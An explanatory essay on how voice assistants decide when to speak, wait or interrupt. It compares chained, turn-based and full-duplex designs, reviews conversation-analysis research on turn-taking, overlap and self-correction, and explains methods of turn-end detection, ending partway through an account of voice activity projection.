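# When Voice Assistants Should Speak, Wait or Interrupt

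## How a voice assistant decides when to speak, and why this is an alignment question

A voice assistant is an AI system that people talk with aloud, on a phone, through a speaker or over a telephone line. Besides choosing what to say, it has to decide when to answer, stay quiet, make a small sound to show that it is listening, stop talking or interrupt. People make these decisions in fractions of a second, mostly without noticing, but engineers have found it hard to build systems that can do the same. Even small habits of timing can affect many people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation.

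Suppose a user is planning when to take some painkillers and has just read aloud from the label that the limit is one tablet at a time and three a day. "So I'll have one now," the user says, "and the next one at..." The user pauses for a second and a half to look at the clock, then continues, "...at ten, and I can have six a day, so tomorrow I'll start at breakfast and..." The assistant has enough information to notice that six is wrong, because the user read out the correct limit a minute ago.

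While the user talks, they have the *floor*, the right to speak at that moment. A speaker can take, hold or yield the floor. A *turn* is a stretch of talk during which both sides treat one speaker as having the floor. During the user's turn, the assistant can stay silent or produce a *backchannel*, a short sign of listening such as "mhm" that does not take the floor.

The user then falls silent. Silence within one person's turn is a *pause*, and silence between two people's turns is a *gap*. This silence is a pause, because people rarely end a sentence with "the next one at". The assistant can wait, murmur, or start talking. Talking now would be an *interruption*, which means starting to speak while another person has the floor and has not reached a *possible completion point*. That is a place where a listener could hear the turn as finished and another person may start. *Overlap* is a looser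 word for two people speaking at once, whether or not either of them minds.

Once the user says "six a day", the assistant has different choices. It can interrupt at once, or wait a second or two and correct the figure at the end of the clause. It can let the user finish the whole plan. It can wait until the user asks a question, which may never happen. It can also keep murmuring "mhm", which is probably the worst option, since the user may well take it as agreement. If it interrupts and the user talks over it, it has to either stop or finish the sentence containing the right number. Any such correction would be an *unasked intervention*, which means speaking up to correct, warn or help when the user has neither asked a question nor requested interruptions. If the user had begun with "stop me if I get this wrong", the assistant would have a *standing permission*, an instruction given beforehand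 that allows interruption for a stated reason.

An assistant's design determines how many of these options it has, and the most important design choice is which part of the system decides when to speak.

### Chained systems

The oldest of the three main designs runs three models in sequence. One turns speech into text, a large language model (the kind of AI behind text chatbots) writes a reply, and a third reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. Traditionally, a small separate component called voice activity detection, which tells speech from silence, decides when the system should speak. In *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the rule that older pipelines followed. Once the sound had crossed an energy threshold and then stayed quiet for about 300 milliseconds, the system treated the user's turn as over and began to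 respond. They write that this worked acceptably for spoken commands and "badly for everything else".

The user's pause over the clock lasts five times as long as that limit, so the assistant would start answering when the sentence has only reached "at". When the user says "six a day" a moment later, the detector registers only that there is more speech, with no words to compare with the label. The language model later in the pipeline has the label and might well detect the conflict, but in the simple form of the design it doesn't run until it receives a finished transcript.

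Engineers have kept the chain for decent reasons. OpenAI still offers it to developers alongside newer designs, and its guide *Voice agents* recommends it where a business wants to inspect the text between stages. The business can run policy checks on a transcript and generate speech only once the system has reached an approved answer, which is useful for a medicines helpline. Most entrants in a challenge at the 2026 ICASSP speech conference also chose chained or partly chained systems, with a light front-end module controlling the timing. *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), which reports on the challenge, attributes this to modularity and control. Typical entries transcribed speech as it arrived and used the partial words as cues, so a modern chain can respond to more of what a speaker says than the 300-millisecond rule suggests. It is still slow, with a minimum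 delay that Lu and colleagues put at roughly half a second, because even if a detector fires within 100 milliseconds, the language model and the speech generator still have to run.

### Turn-based voice models

The next design replaces the three models with one that takes in audio and produces audio, as in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. Such a model can pick up tone and pacing, which a transcript loses, but it still does not control when it speaks. A *turn-based voice model* replies only after a detector has determined that the user has finished and is not just pausing, a task called *turn-end detection*. The much larger voice model cannot begin until then. Two OpenAI engineers, Uberti and Malkani (2026), describe the resulting tradeoff in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*: the assistant cuts the user off if the detector acts too soon, and the reply feels sluggish if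 it acts too late.

OpenAI's developer documentation page *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes two kinds of detector. The default waits for a set period of silence, which is 500 milliseconds in the sample configuration. The alternative uses the user's words to estimate how likely it is that the user has finished, and waits longer when that likelihood is low. In an example from OpenAI's reference pages, a trailing "uhhm" lowers the estimate. The second kind would probably handle the user's pause well, since "the next one at" is plainly unfinished.

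It would still do nothing about the six, because the detector scores only completeness, and a sentence with a false number is as complete as one with the true number. The detector also cannot bring the model in before the end of a turn, however well it reads the words, because its only job is to report that end. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models*, the AI company's May 2026 announcement of a rival design, argues that the detector is much less intelligent than the model it controls, which rules out requests such as "interrupt when I say something wrong". The company also gives an everyday example. A commercial voice system asked to count your push-ups as it watches may reply "Sure thing!" and then stay silent, waiting for a spoken cue that never comes.

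Some systems offer a partial solution. MinMo, from the Chinese company Alibaba, attaches a small predictor to the language model's internal state, so the timing decision can use the model's interpretation of the conversation. The predictor makes two decisions, neither of which is about whether the user is right. According to Lu and colleagues, it decides whether to respond or wait while MinMo is silent. While MinMo is speaking, it decides whether the user wants the floor or is only murmuring along.

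### Full-duplex models

A *full-duplex model* listens and speaks at the same time, so it decides continuously whether to talk. The term comes from telecommunications, where it distinguishes a telephone call from a walkie-talkie. The French laboratory Kyutai released one such model, Moshi, in 2024 and published how it works. Moshi divides time into frames of 80 milliseconds. In every frame it predicts the user's audio and produces its own, which can be silence, along with some text that guides what it says. The same network follows the user's words and produces the speech or silence, so no outside component decides when Moshi may speak. *Instruct-FD* (2026), a test of whether voice systems obey instructions about turn-taking, also contrasts Moshi with systems that use outside detectors, which have less control over when they speak while the user is talking.

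In this design, the part that decides when to speak can also have access to the fact that six contradicts three, but using 80-millisecond frames does not in itself incline a model to correct anyone. Lu and colleagues stress that a design only makes a behaviour possible and that training has to bring it about, so two systems with nearly the same design can behave very differently.

Developers have described more than a dozen recent systems as full-duplex, but Lu and colleagues found that their abilities differ considerably. Mini-Omni2, for example, lets the user interrupt by saying "Stop Omni" but otherwise does not respond to what the user says while it is talking.

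### A fast model that talks and a slower one that thinks

GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, brought the full-duplex design to ordinary ChatGPT users. It has no separate turn detector between the microphone and the model. OpenAI says the voice model chooses "many times per second" whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on a tool. OpenAI has not made public how the model makes this choice. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, training data or architectural details.

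OpenAI also separated talking from harder thinking. When a question needs a web search or careful reasoning, GPT-Live continues the conversation while a stronger model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch, works on the answer. OpenAI calls this delegation. Uberti and Malkani explain that, to keep it quick, the server opens a session with the stronger model when the call begins and loads the conversation so far, so the model is ready before any request arrives. Audio travels on a separate path, so a slow search can delay only its own result, not the voice. Since September, outside developers have been able to pair the voice model with the newer GPT-6 Astra or another company's model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

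Thinking Machines Lab divided the work similarly two months before GPT-Live. Five times a second, its interaction model takes in 200 milliseconds of audio, video or text and generates 200 milliseconds of output. Its input includes silence and overlapping speech, whereas a turn-based model receives only alternating messages. For longer reasoning, the interaction model sends the question and the entire conversation to a background model, then works the results back in at a moment that suits what the user is doing.

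The slices do add a small delay, because a word that begins just after one slice closes cannot affect the output until the next. Lu and colleagues criticize SyncLLM, an earlier system with slices of similar length, for this delay and regard it as full-duplex only in appearance. Their objection seems to apply here too, though a delay of a fifth of a second hardly matters to someone counting tablets.

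A bigger limitation of the split is that the model that decides when to speak is the less capable of the two. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the release, rates the voice models below GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence, and Thinking Machines Lab reports that its own larger models are still too slow to serve in real time. A fast model should be able to handle the example of three against six. But suppose the user names two medicines that are each harmless alone and dangerous together. The fast model has to detect a possible problem before it can ask the stronger model for help. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*, a guide for developers, has them list in advance when the voice model should ask. The stronger model never receives the question if the voice model misses the cue. Even when the voice model catches it, the answer comes back after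 a delay. The user may be talking about something else by then, and the voice model has to judge whether the warning is still worth an interruption.

Other parts of the system can also intervene. A developer's application can watch the transcript and send the voice model an instruction, which, according to OpenAI's guide to delegation, can interrupt whatever the model is saying. OpenAI also runs safety checks during the conversation. These can steer or cut off a reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. But they look for unsafe content, so they may not catch a cheerful reply that miscounts tablets. Some parts of the system also still rely on turns. Uberti and Malkani mention that the chat display and parts of the safety infrastructure need separate messages, so a server uses partial transcripts and timing to work out whose turn it was, and revises its answer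 as more speech comes in.

Developers give up some precision in exchange for these benefits. They write GPT-Live's policy in ordinary language, whereas they set a detector's silence threshold in milliseconds. One of OpenAI's sample policies allows interruption only when it helps, for instance by "preventing a major misunderstanding". This describes what the tablet conversation needs far better than any threshold could, but it is much harder to enforce. OpenAI warns that instructions don't give precise control even over when the model stops talking after a user interrupts, which is a simpler problem.

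### What alignment means for timing

Aligning a voice assistant here means making its behaviour fit what the user wants, what the user would endorse on reflection, and what benefits the user. These three usually agree. An assistant can fail to meet any one of them through bad timing, even if everything it says is correct.

In the first case, the user pauses mid-sentence to read a clock, and the assistant fills the pause by saying, "The label says no more than three a day." This is true, but the user wanted to finish the sentence. The assistant has failed at alignment in the plainest sense, which is doing what the user wants.

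Suppose the user dislikes being cut off and the assistant has adapted. It doesn't correct "six a day" when the user says it, listens while they plan the whole week around that number, and corrects it politely and accurately at the end. The user enjoyed talking without interruption, but now has to discard the plan and, looking back, would probably have preferred to be interrupted.

The hardest case is one where following a user's wishes doesn't benefit them. A user may decide, after careful thought, that an assistant should never interrupt, and may stand by that decision knowing it will sometimes let a mistake through. If the user then swallows two extra tablets while still talking, an assistant that waits for the end of the turn will give an accurate correction too late to help. It has done what the user wants and endorses, but has left them worse off. Whether it should have interrupted depends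 on how far a machine may override someone's considered choice for their own good, which better turn-end detection can't settle.

Timing becomes an alignment question once the part of the assistant that controls it can also follow the meaning of the conversation. A reply that comes half a second late still seems like an ordinary usability problem. An assistant behind a silence detector stays quiet about the six because its timing circuit can't register the mistake. When a full-duplex model has registered the mistake and stays quiet, its training and instructions have produced that silence, and different training could have produced a warning. What developers train and select for therefore matters a good deal. For its published comparisons, OpenAI asked people which conversations they found more pleasant and better-flowing, which comes closest to measuring what users want in the moment.

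Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) invites proposals for grants of $100,000 each. One of the open questions it lists is how a real-time system can detect dangerous requests and behaviour from users "and respond in time".

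## How people take turns in conversation

Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson gave the standard account of turn-taking in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), after about six years of work on tape recordings of natural conversations. The format of a debate or a ceremony settles much of who will speak, for how long and about what. People in ordinary conversation don't agree on these things beforehand, yet one person speaks at a time for the great majority of the time, and the next speaker usually starts with almost no silence in between. The three researchers argued that a small set of rules could produce this pattern if people applied them afresh at every possible change of speaker.

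### Units and rules

People build turns out of units. In English a unit can be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word. In one of the recordings, a speaker mentions having a class in the evening and the listener replies "On Mondays?", which is a complete turn. While a unit is still under way, listeners can tell roughly what it will take to finish it. Conversation analysts call this *projection*. The end of each unit is a possible completion point, and a person who gets the floor is at first entitled to just one unit. When it ends, three rules apply in order:

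1. If the speaker has selected someone to go next, for instance by asking them a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak, and nobody else does.
2. If the speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and the first to start gets the floor.
3. If nobody else starts, the speaker may go on, but doesn't have to.

If the speaker goes on, the same rules apply at each later completion point until someone else takes over. Applying the rules in order prevents a clash in which the speaker picks one person to talk next and someone else starts talking.

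Here is how the rules would work in an invented conversation between three friends who are planning a dinner.

| Line | What happens | How the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maya asks, "Leo, did you book a table?" | Rule 1 selects Leo. Maya named him in her first word, but he waits for the end of the unit. |
| 2 | Leo answers, "Yes, for eight," and stops. | Leo has selected nobody, so rule 2 lets Maya or Priya start. |
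| 3 | Six-tenths of a second go by. | Neither of them starts, so rule 3 lets Leo go on. |
| 4 | Leo adds, "It was the last one they had." | The rules start again from the top when this unit ends. |
| 5 | Priya says, "Eight's late for the kids," starting on Leo's last word. | Rule 2 gives Priya the floor. She projected the end of Leo's sentence and came in slightly early. |
| 6 | Maya begins "We could" just after Priya starts, and breaks off. | Rule 2 rewards the first to start, so two people often start almost together. One of them usually drops out. |
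| 7 | Nobody replies, so Priya looks at Maya and adds, "isn't it?" | Rule 3 lets Priya go on, and she uses the extra words to select Maya under rule 1. |

The silence in line 3 became a pause rather than a gap only because Leo went on. If the same silence had followed Maya's question, the others would have heard it as Leo's, since he owed an answer. If nobody had spoken, it would have become what Sacks and colleagues call a lapse. In one conversation they recorded, two people fell silent once for 14 seconds and once for a minute and a half. People therefore interpret a silence by where it falls and who was due to speak, while a simple silence detector measures only how long it lasts.

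In a group, Priya has to start at the first opportunity, because otherwise Maya may speak first and select somebody else to go next. In a conversation between two people, the listener can let a completion point go by and still be sure of getting a turn eventually. Most conversations with a voice assistant involve only one person, so the assistant rarely needs to hurry to speak.

The assistant may still need to hurry for other reasons. When the user with the painkillers says "and I can have six a day", the clause is grammatically complete at "day". If the user's voice also sounds finished there, rule 2 allows the assistant to start, and this would not count as an interruption. But the opening lasts only a moment, because the user is about to go on with "so tomorrow I'll start at breakfast".

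### Planning a reply before the turn ends

People can use such brief openings because they prepare in advance. The next speaker typically starts about 200 milliseconds after the last one stops. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) compares this gap with laboratory measurements of how long speech takes to prepare. People take about 600 milliseconds to start naming a picture: roughly 175 to settle on the concept, 75 to find the word, 80 to retrieve its sounds, 125 to arrange these into syllables and 145 to prepare to pronounce them. Describing a simple scene, such as a boy kicking a ball, takes about 1,500 milliseconds to prepare.

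Someone who needs 600 milliseconds to prepare and starts speaking 200 milliseconds after the other person stops must have begun preparing at least 400 milliseconds before the other person stopped. For the sentence about the boy and the ball, preparation must have begun at least 1,300 milliseconds before. In the American telephone calls that Levinson and Torreira analysed, a stretch of uninterrupted talk lasted only 1,680 milliseconds on average, so listeners may be composing a reply for much of the time they spend listening. Conversation probably speeds up the early steps of preparation, since a question brings its topic to mind, but Levinson and Torreira doubt that it can speed up the later steps much.

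In many exchanges this early start is easy. *Timing in Conversation*, a later review, gives the example of a customer in a café who hears the barista say "What can" and hardly needs the rest. In an experiment that Levinson and Torreira describe, Bögels and colleagues looked for this early start by recording people's electrical brain activity during a quiz. Some questions included the clue to the answer early ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?"), and others had it at the end. Signs that people were preparing to speak appeared within half a second of the clue, which meant they could appear a second or more before the question ended. To separate these signs from those of ordinary listening, the researchers also had people listen to the same questions just to memorize them.

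Levinson and Torreira conclude that people plan a reply early but hold it back until they hear signs that the other speaker's turn is ending. Preparing a reply and deciding to speak are separate steps. The simplest chained assistants reverse this order, since the language model starts generating a reply only after the detector signals that the user's turn has ended.

The speech researchers Heldner and Edlund disputed that listeners need to predict when a speaker will finish. In recordings of Dutch, Swedish and English, they found that fewer than 1 percent of speaker changes had a gap or overlap shorter than 10 milliseconds. About 40 percent involved overlap. Between 41 and 45 percent had gaps longer than 200 milliseconds, which they argued was long enough for the next speaker to react to the silence or to the sounds just before it.

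Levinson and Torreira reply that 10 milliseconds is an unreasonable standard, since listeners don't notice a gap or overlap shorter than about 120. They also argue that most replies come too quickly to be reactions to silence. Some consonants contain up to 180 milliseconds of silence, so a listener needs about 200 to be sure that the speaker has stopped. Choosing between even two ready-made replies takes another 350. Reacting to silence would therefore take about 550 milliseconds, but between 70 and 82 percent of speaker changes in Heldner and Edlund's own data happened within 500. This seems a good answer for quick replies. Levinson and Torreira accept that the slower ones could still be reactions to silence, and they agree that the sound of a turn's last syllables helps listeners decide when to start.

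Since quick replies are normal, slow ones carry meaning. Gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome answers, such as refusals. In one phone call that Levinson and Torreira quote, the caller asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence and says "Probably not." A voice assistant that is slow for technical reasons could also seem reluctant, at least to a user who hears it as they would a person.

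### Timing across languages

Much of this evidence comes from a few European languages, and anthropologists have often reported that other cultures converse at a very different pace. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) tested these reports on ten languages, from major ones such as Japanese and English to those of small indigenous communities. The study used videos of natural conversation to measure the time from the end of a yes-or-no question to the start of the response. The time was negative if the response began before the question ended.

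The average gap between a question and its answer was 208 milliseconds across all ten languages, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, which summarizes the results. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 469. English was near the middle at 236, but its median was zero, so about half of the English answers had begun by the time the question ended, and a minority of slow answers pulled the average up. In every language, people responded faster when they were confirming something than when they were denying it, when the questioner was looking at them, and when they used a nod or another visible signal rather than speech alone. A voice-only assistant can't use visible signals to respond faster.

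Yes-or-no questions are a narrow sample of conversation, since a question obliges somebody to reply. But *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* reports that, in a Dutch collection, researchers found no significant difference between the timing of answers and that of speaker changes in general. *Speaker-change offsets*, a 2013 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, repeated the measurement on every speaker change in a large set of American telephone calls and found a broadly similar distribution, with about 2,000 times as many data points. Even sign languages have a typical response time of about 200 milliseconds, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*. The exact average is less certain than the general pattern. A more recent study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, put it at only 59 milliseconds.

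Stivers and colleagues conclude that people everywhere try to avoid both overlap and silence, and that cultures differ only in degree. They suggest we are so sensitive to tempo that a quarter-second difference can make foreigners seem to follow different rules of conversation. The anthropological reports partly fit the measurements. *The Origin of Protoconversation* mentions that Nordic countries have a reputation for long silences, and Danish was the slowest language in the sample. A sample of ten languages can't rule out exceptions, though. *Expanded transition spaces* examines conversation in Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language whose speakers seemed to leave longer silences than the literature describes, and discusses an earlier suggestion that different rules might apply there. Either way, an assistant with one fixed delay for all languages would probably seem slow to some users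 and pushy to others.

### When overlap is an interruption

People often talk at the same time without anyone minding. *Towards A Conversation-Analytic Taxonomy of Speech Overlap*, which develops categories for use in artificial agents, treats overlap as a normal product of taking turns and interruption as a violation of conversational norms. Writing in 2000, Schegloff, in *Overlapping talk and the organization of turn-taking for conversation*, described four kinds of overlap that speakers don't usually treat as a problem:

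- The next speaker starts as the current one is finishing, like Priya in line 5.
- A listener produces a backchannel.
- A speaker gets stuck on a name or leaves a sentence open, and somebody else supplies the rest.
- Several people laugh, say goodbye or offer congratulations together, which would sound odd one after another.

It helps to define an interruption by where it occurs and to ask separately whether anyone objects. If the user says "I've been taking, uh, what's it called" and the assistant offers "ibuprofen", this probably counts as an interruption, but it is also exactly what the user wants. Schegloff avoids the word "interruption" in his analysis because he thinks it causes serious problems there, though he doesn't deny that people feel interrupted.

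Most overlapping speech seems to be harmless. Levinson and Torreira measured about 38 hours of telephone calls and found that both people spoke at once only 3.8 percent of the time. About 30 percent of speaker changes involved overlap, but half of those overlaps lasted no more than about 205 milliseconds, roughly the length of a syllable. In a random sample of 200 overlaps, 73 percent included a backchannel or a brief word of agreement. Each call was between two Americans, and a family dinner would no doubt have more overlap.

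When both speakers do want the floor, they compete for it by getting louder, raising their pitch, repeating words or stretching a sound. In one of Schegloff's recordings, a woman saying "into the city" notices that her friend is also talking. She holds the "s" until the friend reaches the end of a sentence, then repeats her own clause without overlap. In another, a man in a used-furniture shop tries seven times to make a remark about a broken window, beginning "the least they could have done", while two others talk over him. The speakers may care a great deal about who stops, but Schegloff observes that conversation as a system only needs one of them to stop, and it makes no difference which.

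How much people enjoy overlapping speech depends on who they are talking with. The linguist Deborah Tannen recorded a Thanksgiving dinner in 1978 at which some guests came from New York and others from California and England. The New Yorkers talked over one another to show interest, and understood it that way when others did it to them. Tannen called this a high-involvement style. Guests who were used to waiting their turn tended to stop talking when someone talked over them. In research on telephone calls in several languages, people overlapped more with those they knew than with strangers. An assistant that chimes in while the user is speaking could therefore seem warm to one user and rude to another, even with identical words and timing.

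### Does interruption track power?

Sacks and colleagues urge caution in inferring a person's power from how much they talk. They quote the psychologist Robert Bales, who regarded the time a person spends talking in a small group as almost a direct measure of the power they have tried to exercise, because everyone else has to give up that time. But questions such as "what?" and "who?" give the next turn back to the previous speaker, so two people can end up doing most of the talking in a group without either outranking the rest.

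The longest-running dispute is over whether men interrupt more than women. In 1975 Don Zimmerman and Candace West reported that in eleven conversations between a man and a woman, the men made 46 of the 48 interruptions. They interpreted this as dominance. Later findings conflict. Levinson and Torreira cite a study in which men were more likely than women to overlap the other speaker. Yuan, Liberman and Cieri, in a 2007 paper quoted by Language Log, found that women overlapped more than men in telephone calls, and that both sexes overlapped more when talking to a woman.

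Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. Zimmerman and West tried to count only intrusions, whereas the telephone study included early starts and talk in the middle of the other person's turn that was mostly backchannels. In 1998 Kristin Anderson and Campbell Leaper combined 43 studies and found that men interrupted slightly more than women overall. The difference was clearer in studies that looked specifically at intrusive interruptions. Some link between interruption and dominance is therefore plausible, but it is much weaker than the 1975 figures suggested, and a raw count of overlaps is poor evidence of it.

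It also isn't obvious which way the link between power and interruption runs. Margaret Thatcher was one of the most powerful people in Britain when Beattie, Cutler and Pearson (1982) published *Why is Mrs Thatcher interrupted so often?* in *Nature*. They traced many of the interruptions to her intonation, which fell at points where she had not finished, so interviewers heard an ending and started to speak. They interrupted her in the sense that she lost the floor mid-turn, but they thought they were following the rules of turn-taking.

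### Leaving room for self-correction

The rules so far cover when anyone may speak, whatever they have to say. Corrections follow a further pattern, in which people correct themselves far more often than others correct them. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) calls this a *preference*, meaning a regularity in how conversation is organized rather than anyone's wish.

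A speaker who makes a mistake gets the first chances to fix it, within the same turn and in the brief moment after it ends. The listener's main chance comes in the next turn, but the listener usually points to the problem and leaves the speaker to fix it. In one example, three children are playing water tag, and Steven has to count to ten. He says "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan evidently knows what is wrong, but she lets him reach ten before asking, "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" He repeats the mistake, and Nancy asks, "Eleven?" Steven then says, "Seven, eight, nine, ten," without either girl having said "seven", and Susan tells him that's better.

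Listeners often wait a little longer before correcting a speaker than before giving an ordinary reply. In another recording, somebody says that "they stopped me from selling cigarettes" that morning. A full second passes before a listener asks, "From selling cigarettes?", and the speaker changes it to "buying". Schegloff and colleagues regard the delay as important evidence. Ordinary replies often overlap the end of the previous turn slightly, but corrections from listeners rarely do. Listeners seem to be giving the speaker an extra chance to fix the mistake, which is more than the turn-taking rules require.

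Schegloff and colleagues' argument is weakest where no correction comes, because they rely on transcripts, which don't show whether a listener noticed a mistake and kept quiet or missed it. The preference for self-correction may therefore look stronger than it is. Speakers also often notice their own mistakes first, so some self-correction would happen even without tact from listeners.

Once the speaker has finished, though, listeners can raise a problem quickly and directly. Sacks and colleagues found that someone who starts second can still take the turn from whoever started first if their first words show that they haven't understood what was just said. Together, the two papers describe a listener who waits for the end of the turn, perhaps a moment longer, and then has a strong claim to speak next.

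In the tablets example, a friend would probably let the user finish saying "six a day" and then ask, "Six?" The question takes half a second, identifies the exact problem and lets the user correct it themselves by saying "three, sorry". This works only if the user stops or slows down after "day". If they carry straight on, the friend must either interrupt or let them plan around the wrong number.

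People relax the preference for self-correction when the speaker can't be expected to find the mistake alone. Schegloff and colleagues note that adults correct children more readily than each other, and suggest that this helps children learn to monitor their own speech. The same reasoning would apply to a language student who has asked for help with pronunciation, since waiting for self-correction doesn't help if the student can't hear the mistake.

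Giving speakers time to correct themselves usually delays a conversation by only a second or two, but in an emergency that delay can be dangerous. A passenger who sees a cyclist in the driver's path doesn't wait for the driver to finish a sentence. The 1977 analysis is based on everyday talk, so it doesn't measure how much danger it takes before people stop waiting. Outside emergencies, even a correct interruption can be badly received. In a footnote, Schegloff and colleagues quote a scene from Dickens's *Bleak House* in which the Lord Chancellor refers to a "young girl" and a lawyer interrupts to say "boy". The Chancellor starts his sentence again with exaggerated clarity, mentioning both a girl and a boy, and the lawyer is crushed.

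### How well the model holds up, and whether it binds a machine

The main rival to the 1974 model came from the psychologist Starkey Duncan, who proposed at about the same time that speakers signal when the listener can take a turn. They might lower their pitch, lengthen the final syllable or end a gesture, much as radio operators say "over". Such cues do accompany most changes of speaker. But if people waited for a signal, overlap should happen only when somebody misread or ignored one. Instead, it clusters where the 1974 rules predict, such as when two people start at once or when a speaker adds "isn't it" to a finished sentence. The meaning of a cue also depends on context. In English, a rising pitch can mark the end of a question but the middle of a story. Levinson and Torreira think that Duncan's signals may still form part of a fuller account. This would be compatible with the 1974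 paper, which doesn't explain how listeners anticipate the end of a unit.

A more serious criticism is that the model can be hard to refute. If people talk one at a time, they are following the rules. If they overlap, Schegloff can answer that they are still aiming to talk one at a time, since he says outright that people can often miss an aim and still hold it. The model can still be tested by looking at what people do when they overlap. If they share this aim, they should treat competing talk as a problem and try to resolve it, and in Schegloff's recordings they break off, get louder or start again. The model would fail in a community where people talked over one another at length, each saying something different, and nobody reacted. Counting overlaps doesn't show how people react to them, so Heldner and Edlund's figure of 40 percent is weaker evidence against the model than it may seem.

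The rules describe fairly well what people do, but that alone doesn't mean a machine should follow them. Schegloff regards turn-taking less as politeness than as an institution that lets people get things done through talk. Without it, people couldn't rely on an answer following a question or a reply following an offer. Anyone who wants to accomplish something in conversation therefore has a reason to cooperate in taking turns, and so does an assistant, because its purpose is to help the user accomplish things.

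A more practical reason for an assistant to follow the rules is that users will keep applying them whatever it does. They will leave short pauses and expect the assistant to speak in them. They may take a slow answer as a sign of doubt, and feel cut off if the assistant speaks while they are mid-clause. Similarly, the left side of the road is no better than the right, but drivers in Britain need to use it because everyone else does.

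This reason applies to some turn-taking rules more than others. The rule that the first to start gets the floor is fair when Maya and Priya both want to speak, but an assistant has no obvious stake in having its say. Its designers can have it give way almost every time, except when what it has to say matters to the user. The preference for self-correction mostly benefits the person who made the mistake, so an assistant has good reason to respect it, but much less once waiting would leave that person worse off.

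People also agree to change the rules. Sacks and colleagues treat conversation as one of several turn-taking systems, alongside interviews, meetings and debates. In a debate, for example, speakers accept that the chair may cut them off. Someone who says "stop me if I get this wrong" makes a smaller change of the same kind by giving the listener standing permission to interrupt.

Without such an amendment, the rules are little help in deciding when a mistake is serious enough to interrupt, because they don't depend on what anyone is saying and apply equally to a warning about an overdose and a remark about the weather. In a 2013 comment on the Language Log post, a reader wished that computers would "shut up when I'm talking" except in emergencies, but added that they would first have to understand what an emergency is.

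## Telling a pause from the end of a turn

Even the simplest turn-taking rule requires an assistant to recognise when the user has finished, a task called turn-end detection. The assistant can err by *cutting in* (starting to talk during a pause) or by *lagging* (staying silent after the user has finished). A detector that relies on silence alone can reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other.

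In a hypothetical example, a user pauses four times during a turn, and each pause has a 10 percent chance of lasting longer than 0.7 seconds. If the detector declares the turn over after 0.7 seconds of silence, the chance that the user gets through all four pauses is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, so the assistant interrupts about 34 percent of turns. If the developer raises the limit to 1.5 seconds, and each pause has a 2 percent chance of lasting longer than that, the assistant interrupts about 8 percent of turns. But every reply comes 0.8 seconds later, even when the user hasn't paused during the turn.

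On these numbers, the longer limit is probably worth having. Over 100 turns it prevents about 27 interruptions and adds 80 seconds of waiting, so it saves time overall if each interruption would have wasted more than three seconds. Restarting a long sentence easily takes that long. But a reply that comes a second and a half late can sound reluctant. The calculation also treats the pauses as independent. If long pauses come in clusters, because a user is tired or the subject is difficult, the assistant cuts in on fewer than 34 percent of turns, but most of the interruptions happen to the same few people.

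Pauses and turn endings are harder to tell apart in real conversation. Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) recorded about 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors for *TurnBench*, a project led by the voice company Sesame AI, and had three people label each stretch of speech. The median pause within a turn lasted 0.51 seconds, while the median gap between speakers was 0.38 seconds, excluding the many changes of speaker that began in overlap. Both medians were almost the same in a large set of American telephone calls. A typical silence is therefore longer within a turn than at the end of one, and a detector with the half-second limit in OpenAI's sample configuration would cut in on about half of these pauses. The actors mostly didn't wait for silence. When the speaker changed without an interruption, the next speaker started a median of 151 milliseconds before the other had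 finished.

### Clues in the words and the voice

A detector can reduce both errors at once if it varies its waiting time, as OpenAI's word-based detector does. It needs evidence other than the silence to set that time.

Wording is the most obvious clue, and it is enough to show that a speaker who pauses after "the next one at" has not finished. It can also mislead, because a sentence is often complete several times before the turn ends. "Can I take it with food" is a complete question, but the speaker may go on to add "or only with water". At "food", a listener has to rely on the pitch of the voice and the length of the last syllable to tell whether more is coming. *How Much Does Prosody Help Turn-taking?* (Ekstedt and Skantze, 2022) tested whether a prediction model uses such features by altering them in recordings, including single sentences written so that telling whether the turn was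 over depended on them. The model had learned to use several of them without being programmed to measure pitch or rhythm.

A quick breath in can also help, since it often means the speaker is about to go on, though a poor microphone may miss it or a noise filter may remove it. Context matters most when the user says only a few words. "Yes" is a complete turn after a yes-or-no question. But if the assistant has just asked for a ten-digit phone number, a user who stops after six digits has not finished, even if the sixth sounded final.

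### Predicting who will speak next

The best-known way to combine these clues is *voice activity projection*, which Ekstedt and Skantze (2022), in *Voice Activity Projection*, developed at the KTH institute in Stockholm. They trained a small neural network to predict, at every moment of a conversation between two people, which of them will be talking over the next two seconds. It works like this:

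1. The network takes in the sound of the conversation a hundred times a second, along with a summary of who has done the talking so far.
2. It divides the next two seconds into four bins lasting 200, 400, 600 and 800 milliseconds. The later bins are longer because the more distant future is harder to predict.
3. In each bin, each person is either talking or not. Two people and four bins make eight yes-or-no values, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible futures.
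4. The network assigns a probability to each of the 256.
5. When both people are silent, a simple program adds up the probabilities of the futures in which only the last speaker talks in the two later bins, and does the same for the other person. Whoever has the larger total is the predicted next speaker.

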